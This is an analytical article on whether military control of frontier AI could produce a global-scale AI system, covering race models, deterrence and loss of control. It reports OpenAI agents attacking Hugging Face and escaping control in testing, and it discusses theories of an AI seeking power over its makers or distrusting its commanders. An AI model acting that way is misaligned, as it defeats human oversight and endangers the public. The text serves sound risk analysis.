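# Concentration of advanced AI in military institutions and the risk of a global-scale AI system

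## The claim and the terms it uses

The concentration of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in military institutions is a topic in AI governance, the study of how states, companies and other bodies direct the technology. The main concern is that defence leaders, each afraid of falling behind a rival, could bring about an AI system able to act decisively across the world, under the command of very few people or nobody. Critics answer that private companies hold the technology, that it spreads quickly, and that armed forces adopt it late.

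Military-industrial institutions are armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies, together with the companies that supply them. The term includes suppliers because armed forces buy most of what they use. Examples are the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) and a firm that sells it software. The technology at issue is chiefly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which analysts often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

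### Five steps

Laid end to end, the argument runs as follows.

1. Very capable AI would give a state a large military advantage.
2. Defence leaders will therefore seek it.
3. They can get it ahead of others, or keep it from them.
4. They will give it worldwide reach and authority to act.
5. People then misuse it, or it escapes their control.

In the modest version of the advantage in step 1, AI helps an army plan faster, read intelligence better and fly cheaper drones. In the extreme version, AI brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, even those with nuclear weapons. Many writers tie the extreme version to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, the global catastrophe researchers Turchin and Denkenberger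 thought that much narrower AI might be enough. One route they describe to such an advantage is AI that helps the secret service of a nuclear superpower make better use of the forces, information and money it already has.

Leaders act on what they expect, so step 2 could happen even if the expected advantage never arrived.

Step 3 contains two claims, one about getting a capability first and one about keeping it from others. A state can get a capability first without inventing it, by buying it, compelling a company to hand it over, or taking over the company. If the state buys it, the terms of the purchase affect how the military can use it. Under an "any lawful use" term, for example, the military may use a supplier's AI for every purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it. Keeping the capability from others requires holding back diffusion, the spread of a capability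 from its first holder to others. Two of the critics' replies, that companies hold the technology and that it spreads fast, are objections to step 3. Their point about late adoption is mainly an objection to step 4, because a system that is still in a pilot project has neither reach nor authority.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that people might grant such authority because military pressure and a sense of threat make them value speed, scale and autonomy more. The paper concerns wars short of a clash between great powers, so if it is right, the pressure could build well before any war between, say, the United States and China.

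### Misuse and loss of control

The two harms in step 5 differ in whether the AI system does what its commanders want. Misuse is harm from a system that obeys them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, gives a small example. It reports that security analyses by AI companies indicate that groups associated with states use AI tools to assist their cyber operations. This is misuse because the tools work as their users intend, and the harm comes from what those users intend.

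Loss of control is harm from an AI system that no longer obeys the people who should command it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the lawsuit that followed in November. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The episode is good evidence that capable agents sometimes act without authorisation, but it is weak evidence about what one would do inside a military command, since these agents belonged to a company and had no weapons.

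Writers use "loss of control" for events of very different size. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a scale that rates these events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A deviation is low on both. A bounded loss of control is severe, but people can end it. A strict loss of control is severe and very hard to end. The attack on Hugging Face probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for the top, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Step 5 is globally important because of this strict kind.

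Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require three conditions at once. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities but not at the level required, and they reported wide disagreement among experts about whether any system would ever reach that level. Of these conditions, armed forces have the most say over deployment. Bengio and colleagues assess a deployment by its criticality (how important the connected systems are), access (the channels through which the AI can affect the world) and permissions (what the AI may do). A deployment in a military command could easily rate high on all three.

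Passive loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues call it, does not fit neatly into either harm. In this case, people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control. Commanders have less and less influence over what happens, even though the system never disobeys them.

### When a system counts as global in scale

Existing definitions of military AI are too broad for this argument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), for example, counts any system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That suits a paper about arms control, but it takes in a program for ordering boots. The working definition adopted here has four parts, and a global-scale AI system, whether one system or a tightly linked set, must meet all of them:

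- **Wide ability.** It can do many kinds of intellectual work, such as planning, hacking and managing supplies.
- **Worldwide reach.** It can affect events on any continent, through networks, machines or people who follow its instructions.
- **Authority to act.** It proceeds without a person's approval at each step.
- **Single command.** One person, office or small group can direct the whole of it.

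Longwatch is an invented example of a system that a large country's navy uses to track submarines. It draws on sensors in every ocean, sends unarmed drones after whatever it finds without needing human approval, and takes its orders from one headquarters. It has reach, authority and a single command, but it lacks wide ability because it can only follow submarines. It also covers only the first part of the kill chain, which runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

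The same country's defence ministry licenses a frontier model to forty military commands around the world, whose officers use it to draft plans, summarise intelligence and write code. It has wide ability and worldwide reach, but it does not meet the condition of authority because an officer approves everything it proposes. It also does not meet the condition of single command, since each military command runs its own copy under its own rules.

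Now suppose the ministry links the forty copies, lets them direct Longwatch and some armed systems like it, puts one headquarters in charge, and replaces the approval of each action with a standing order. The result meets all four parts and requires no new invention. A country could arrive at a global-scale AI system through a series of routine administrative decisions.

Authority is the hardest part to judge in practice. A rule that an officer must approve every action means little if the officer has only a few seconds for each and nearly always agrees.

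Single command is a weaker idea than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Two hostile states could each own a global-scale AI system, and then there would be no singleton. If such a system escaped control, its parts might still act together, but no person would be directing them.

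### Concentration among states, among firms and inside one institution

Concentration means that a few states, a few firms, or a few people inside one institution hold a large share of a capability. Writers switch between these meanings and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one country contains 70 percent of the world's compute, that five competing firms own nearly all of it, and that the country's armed forces own 1 percent. Compute is then highly concentrated among states and fairly concentrated among firms. Whether it is concentrated in military hands depends on facts that the figures leave out, such as what the firms have agreed to sell and what the law lets the government take. The figures also don't show how many officials could direct the use of the military's own 1 percent, which could be as few as three or as many as three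 hundred.

The spread of frontier models makes it less likely that one state will dominate, but does little to prevent a small group from seizing power at home. If the models spread to twenty countries, no state or firm would still have a large lead, which counts against step 3. But each of the twenty governments could still place its system under the control of a handful of people.

### Where the idea comes from

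Worry about military institutions is much older than worry about AI. On 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned Americans on television against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, in the National Archives, includes his reasons. The United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, but by 1961 it had a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked directly in defence, and annual spending on military security exceeded the net income of all US corporations. Eisenhower thought the build-up necessary but feared its political influence, which gives defence institutions a motive for step 2 that does not depend on any rival.

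A less famous passage of the speech fits AI at least as well. Eisenhower said that research had grown costly and that a rising share of it served the federal government, and he warned that federal money could come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of the opposite danger, that policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Today much of that elite works for AI companies. If the critics are right that companies hold the technology, his warning about the elite applies somewhat more to AI, and his warning about federal money somewhat less.

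In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into eight pathways, by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, when the system changes itself). Most safety research at the time dealt with mistakes. Yampolskiy argued that deliberate design was the worse problem and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. His main examples were robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. He added that human approval of drone strikes was a logistical limitation, not a technical one, and that militaries could remove it at any time.

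Misuse corresponds to Yampolskiy's "on purpose", and loss of control mostly to "by mistake" and "independently". Some cases are both. If hackers take over an armed robot, its army has lost control of it and the hackers are misusing it. Yampolskiy also wrote that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, but gave no source, and step 3 depends heavily on whether something similar is true now. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, later based its own classification by cause on Yampolskiy's scheme, partly because the scheme was simple and much cited. This suggests the scheme is useful for classifying risks, but it isn't evidence of how likely any of the eight pathways is.

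Turchin and Denkenberger built a larger grid that classifies AI catastrophes by the power of the AI and by whose decisions or errors cause them. Several of its entries are military. They list a wrong command to a robotic army under human error, and a doomsday weapon for global blackmail under AI that serves malevolent people. They put a decisive strategic advantage from narrow AI among the risks people knowingly take for gain. Arms races have their own column because each party may act rationally, and restraining any one of them will not stop the race. The grid holds several dozen scenarios, and they left the relative probabilities to future work. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, they argued that advanced AI and national defence will tend to merge.

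### Which evidence can test which step

The likelihood of such a chain is easy to overestimate because each step can look plausible by itself. If each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain has about a 17 percent chance. At 90 percent a step, the chance is about 59 percent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise note that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. They also caution that blocking one step lowers the risk from that pathway but leaves other routes to examine.

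Seven kinds of evidence bear on the five steps, but none covers all five. Step 5 is the hardest to test because nobody has yet built a global-scale AI system to misuse or lose.

| Kind of evidence | Steps it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of races, of lasting leads and of seizures of power | 2, 3 and 5 | The results depend on the assumptions |
| History of earlier technologies | 2 and 3 | AI may spread differently from bombs or computers |
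| Measurement of compute, money and models | 3 | Ownership today leaves open who could take over tomorrow |
| Official plans, contracts and laws | 2, 3 and 4 | Institutions do not carry out everything they plan |
| The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic | 3 and 4 | It is one case in one country |
| AI systems in current military use | 1 and 4 | Secrecy hides much of the record |
| Simulated crises, exercises with people, and surveys | 2 and 5 | Neither people nor models face real consequences |

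## Theory: why defence leaders might race to build such a system

In step 2 of the argument, defence leaders seek very capable AI because they expect an advantage from it. Theorists of AI races also ask how much caution these leaders would give up to get it before a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem that later writers still build on. The competitors in the model are "teams", which could be companies or states.

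### A race in which caution costs speed

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, it is a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its own enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

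Take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *L*, and the enmity *e*. The runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which is worth almost *s* − *L*. Overtaking pays when

*s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

If the leader's safety level is above *L*/*e*, the runner-up cuts its own safety to get ahead and the leader responds in kind. This continues until the leader's safety falls to *L*/*e*, where the runner-up has nothing more to gain. A leader whose lead is larger than the enmity can maintain total safety. The leader's safety is therefore the smaller of 1 and *L*/*e*, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

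With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays put. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent. Other values of the lead and enmity give these chances of disaster:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
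|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Close races are dangerous even between teams that only mildly dislike each other.

Extra teams usually raise the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and every team knows every other team's capability, the formulas give an average risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

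Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information is usually harmful too. Suppose two bitter rivals have capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. A team that knows neither capability gains only a small chance of winning by reducing its precautions, but a team that knows its rival is just ahead also knows how little caution it must give up to overtake it.

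These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI is so powerful that coming second is worth little to a hostile team, and that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. It also assumes that each unit of caution reduces speed by one unit, so the race would weaken if careful engineering also made AI more useful. The runner-up can respond only by cutting its own safety, because the model leaves out attacks, theft and treaties. Nobody knows how to measure a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales, so its percentages can't serve as forecasts. Still, enmity is probably greater between two hostile armed forces than between two companies, and in this model that alone makes a military race more dangerous than a commercial one with the same lead.

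### How military ownership might change the AI

Turchin and Denkenberger think that rivalry would also change what the competitors build. They reason that any AI with global goals would seek power over whatever might stop it, including its makers, states, rival development teams and other AIs. They call this the "militarisation drive". It would affect even a benevolent AI, because protecting everyone requires being able to reach everyone. Armed forces are already adopting AI in drones and will extend it to logistics, targeting and strategic planning. One system would then combine the AI's drive to arm itself with the state's defence programme.

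Turchin and Denkenberger expect a military AI to progress faster than its competitors. An AI that rebels early must escape its makers and improve itself at the same time, and these tasks interfere with each other. An AI that works with its owners does not need to escape, and the owners can help if its self-improvement stalls. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the owners most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world are probably military.

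The speed argument favours AI that cooperates with its owners, but it is doubtful that it favours military owners. A company's AI can cooperate just as well, and Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an organisation like Google may be the best place for such a project. They also describe the race of their day as mainly between companies and universities. They answer that governments may seize civilian research once its military value becomes clear, so military ownership depends on a takeover that may not happen.

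The argument about distorted values has two parts. The first is that the means can displace the end. A system that is better at violence than at negotiation will tend to choose violence, and it may go on preparing for the next enemy forever. The argument's example is the Soviet Union, which spent enormous sums on arms that could have gone to the workers it claimed to serve. The second part is about who would start such a project. Cautious people may decline, which leaves people who take risks and want power, and an AI that faithfully shares their values will also value risk and power. The AI would then be misused even though it was under perfect control. The evidence consists of analogies with states and ideologies, so the point about people is more convincing than the one about machines.

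Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, adopt much of this reasoning and ask what happens if superintelligence arrives in a world where war is still normal. A state might use the superintelligence to fight for global domination, or the superintelligence might fight for domination on its own behalf. They suggest that a state's attempt could lead to the superintelligence making its own. For example, engineers might give a system goals meant to benefit all of humanity, and politicians facing a rival might then order hasty changes so that it serves the nation. The changes could leave the system with conflicting goals and lead it to distrust the people who give it orders. No one can test this account of how a superintelligence would react, but political pressure to rewrite a system's goals is easy to imagine.

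Carayannis and Draper propose a treaty that commits states not to wage war on each other, with a companion convention that bans superintelligence weapons. They think states would join partly from self-interest and partly for their standing among other states. They cite an archival study that found both motives led Britain and the United States to accept the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The peace treaty would take effect once 40 states had ratified it, even if no state in the race was among them. Carayannis and Draper also cite a 2017 survey that found little evidence of military projects to build general AI, so they saw the danger as mostly in the future.

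### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He doubted that it would look like outright nationalisation. The AI companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

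His first reason is that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon, and he thinks no chief executive should control it, whereas constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained armies. He also thinks companies cannot stop Chinese spies from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Competition would push companies to rush through the most dangerous period, when somebody may need to give up part of the lead to be careful. Only a government, he thinks, could protect the data centres from attack and make other countries accept limits on their own projects.

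Aschenbrenner admits that a government might handle safety badly, but he thinks start-ups would be worse. A system that enforced limits abroad would need worldwide reach, and one of his main reasons for favouring the plan is its single chain of command. The plan would therefore, by design, supply much of what a global-scale AI system requires.

The top recommendation to Congress in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*). In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that pooling the country's compute under one organisation would alone bring larger training runs forward by about a year. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader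 be more careful. But every rival would also learn from a national project that a race was on, and their enmity might grow.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, is more worried about the race itself. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, separates a contest with China for economic and military supremacy, which he wants the United States to win, from a race to superintelligence, which he thinks countries can only survive. He groups his proposals under the words "protect", "promote" and "prepare":

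- **Protect.** Tighten export controls, fund research on controlling AI at the level of the Manhattan Project, and plan for raids on AI sites, missile strikes and attempts to assassinate leading researchers.
- **Promote.** Remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, so that what took years takes months.
- **Prepare.** Test models in secret for dangerous abilities, watch for foreign AGI programmes, and seek a "grand bargain" with China.

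Beall would consider nationalisation if AGI threatened the constitutional order. His interest in defence preparedness comes largely from a fear of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to fall permanently behind.

The two races would be hard to separate in practice. Chinese leaders would see the US armed forces adopting AI faster, chip controls tightening and data centres being hardened against attack, but they would have to trust that Washington was holding back on superintelligence. Monitoring foreign programmes also has mixed effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about a rival's progress usually increases the danger, but the US and China would each need that knowledge to tell whether the other was keeping to a bargain.

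### Why racing might defeat itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts these premises but argues that they count against racing.

If so, a US project that could disable the nuclear forces of China or Russia would threaten their survival, and they would have reason to stop it before it was finished. They could try cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, and some strategists hope to turn that threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war:

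- Its rivals fail to grasp what superintelligence means. Then they aren't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff.
- Its rivals believe they can still win. Then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they are more tempted to use force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

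A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if the system gives a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, and a sudden leap leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Loss of control would also do more harm, since a system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's. Even if the state kept control, the few people in command could dominate their own country.

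Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does better by racing no matter what the other does.

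The result depends on the payoff of 2 for dominating the world. A leader who would rather dominate the world than share a safe one might value that outcome at 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want security more than supremacy, but some leaders plainly do not.

They also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival still races. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it trusted an agreement to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. This is why so much of their case depends on verification, meaning ways to check that a state is keeping its promise.

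The trap applies only to those who expect a decisive advantage. A general who wants AI for better logistics and cheaper drones doesn't threaten anyone's survival in the same way, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The modest version of step 1 could therefore still lead armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

### If only one side holds back

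Supporters of racing reply that if one side holds back, the other will get ahead. According to *Global, selective, or both?*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made this argument about autonomous weapons, saying that the United States could not safely give them up unless its enemies did too. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used similar reasoning against a proposed ban on superintelligence, warning that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

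In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner doubts that even an agreement would last. He argues that if a lead of a few months is decisive, a state that secretly breaks the treaty could gain everything. Nuclear cuts in the 1980s were more stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by cheating. He would rather the United States build a lead of about two years, use some of it to slow down for safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win.

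This fits the race model, in which a longer lead allows more caution. However, the model leaves out the possibility that the runner-up attacks, and Katzke and Futerman would expect China to attack when it sees that it will lose. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and hopes that offering a deal would prevent it. He also thinks a state could cheat in secret, whereas Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too big to hide. Who is right probably depends on how much compute the last stage of development requires. If a modest data centre is enough, inspectors could easily miss it.

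Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can test the reply. Two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let a catastrophe be far worse than losing. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

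When evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give two thresholds for the cost. Below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses, as the critics of restraint expect. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do whatever the other does, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

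If one state has a large lead, 0.3 on the model's scale, it prefers to pause at any cost above zero, while the state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.9. By racing while the leader pauses, the weaker state raises its chance of winning from about 5 percent to 18 percent. The leader still wins 82 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

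However, a state that "pauses" in this sense can still win, so it is more like a state that develops AI very carefully than one that has stopped. A leader that stopped completely would give up much more, so the reply is stronger against a one-sided ban than against one-sided caution.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more attractive to them. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the national AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows concern among researchers, the public and civilian officials, but it is weak evidence of how defence leaders weigh a loss of control against defeat by a rival.

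## Theory: whether being first would bring lasting dominance

Advocates of racing, and Katzke and Futerman, who argue against it, all assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such an advantage, the losers of a race could catch up later, so losing would be much less frightening.

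### How a lead of months could become a gap of generations

Bostrom's argument depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, compared with how far apart the leading projects are in time. If the transition takes days and the second-place project is months behind, the leader will reach superintelligence before any other project reaches human-level AI. If it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at the same time and none will dominate.

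In recent versions of the argument, AI capabilities are expected to rise quickly once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because progress no longer has to wait for human experts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion" in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader automates its research three months before its rival does, and that automation makes progress 20 times faster. In those three months the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate. The rival then automates too and progresses at the same speed, so it stays three months behind, though three months now amounts to a very large gap in ability. The leader therefore has about three months to turn its ability into power, unless it can stop the rival from making the same progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,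 2025) describes stopping rivals as the last step of the argument, in which the leader uses force or threats to shut down every other AI programme.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as a lead of decades was in the Gulf War of 1991, his main illustration. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

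The comparison has two weaknesses. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its superior weapons in large numbers and trained its soldiers to use them. A state three years ahead in AI might have only better designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to close that gap by building billions of drones, but he allows up to a decade for the explosive economic growth this would require. For a lead of only months, he relies on weapons that need less industry, such as superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases.

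### What each camp has to assume

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first state to develop sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, and the replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the world order.

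| Question | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI progress speed up sharply? | Yes | Yes | Less than the others expect |
| Could AI overturn the military balance? | Yes, for whoever has it first | Yes, but the AI would hold the power | No |
| Can people keep control? | Yes | Probably not | Well enough to avoid catastrophe |
| What is the main danger? | A rival gets there first | Humanity loses control for good | Unemployment, mass manipulation and concentrated wealth |

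The dominance doctrine depends on the most assumptions. AI progress must be rapid, it must produce weapons that nobody can counter, and the AI must still obey its owners. Someone who expects rapid progress but doubts that the AI will obey belongs to the extinction camp. Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might not remain stable internally, and that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

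In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. This view is hard to place in this scheme because, if it is right, AI could progress as fast as the dominance doctrine expects and still not bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

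### Whether one step ahead is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI would beat everything below it, though supporters of racing seem to imagine such a level. An army with AI of level 30 might overwhelm one with AI of level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overwhelm one with AI of level 29. If progress comes in small steps, the leader must get many steps ahead to dominate.

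Several things make lasting dominance difficult. Extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means resisting the most capable states. But AI might discover more efficient ways to train AI, and the resulting systems would then discover still better ones. A small lead could grow quickly if each gain were not much smaller than the last, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider an open question.

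Military force also depends on quantity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, strength still comes mainly from having many of the most important weapons. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought slow progress in robotics would hold back production, but this argument weakens as robots improve.

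The case against racing depends on these doubts more than it may seem to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing appear to have in mind. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state races. To account for the dangers of a hurried race, they lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1. Each state would still race, because racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if its rival races and 4 rather than 3 if its rival does not. The choice changes only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, or if a state's own restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that both conditions hold.

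### What it would take to overcome nuclear retaliation

A decisive advantage has to work even against a nuclear power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain that nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. An attacker could remove that ability by destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, disabling the command network used to launch them, or shooting down the missiles fired in return.

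As long as a rival can still retaliate after a nuclear first strike, even great superiority brings limited control. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy notes that the United States has little leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

An attacker must find the weapons before destroying them. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which keep moving and can hide in tunnels or under bridges. Submarines are even harder to find because seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

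AI might help find submarines by combining faint clues that people would miss, such as sonar signals, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that satellites could pick up. Winter-Levy replies that this would need an enormous number of sensors and underwater drones, some of them in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. A navy could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. He accepts that submarines could become trackable for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

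A first strike also has to succeed everywhere at once. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 only about a third of the time. Raising that to 99 percent would require a success rate of about 99.99 percent per target. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine and a good decoy could protect them all. But a few survivors are enough to retaliate, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

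*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble pays. Let *V* be the value of victory, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of mounting the attack, and *p* the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The attacker breaks even when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0, which gives *V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

If mounting the attack itself involves no losses, an attacker with a one-in-three chance of success must value victory at twice the damage from retaliation for the attack to be worthwhile. With a 99 percent chance, victory has to be worth only about 1 percent of that damage. Deterrence therefore weakens greatly as a disarming strike becomes reliable, although 1 percent of the damage from a nuclear war is still a great deal.

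The paper argues that this restraint is missing from a race to AGI. In its model, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't strike back, and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. But the model assumes complete dominance from the start. If the loser keeps its submarines, the nuclear formula applies again.

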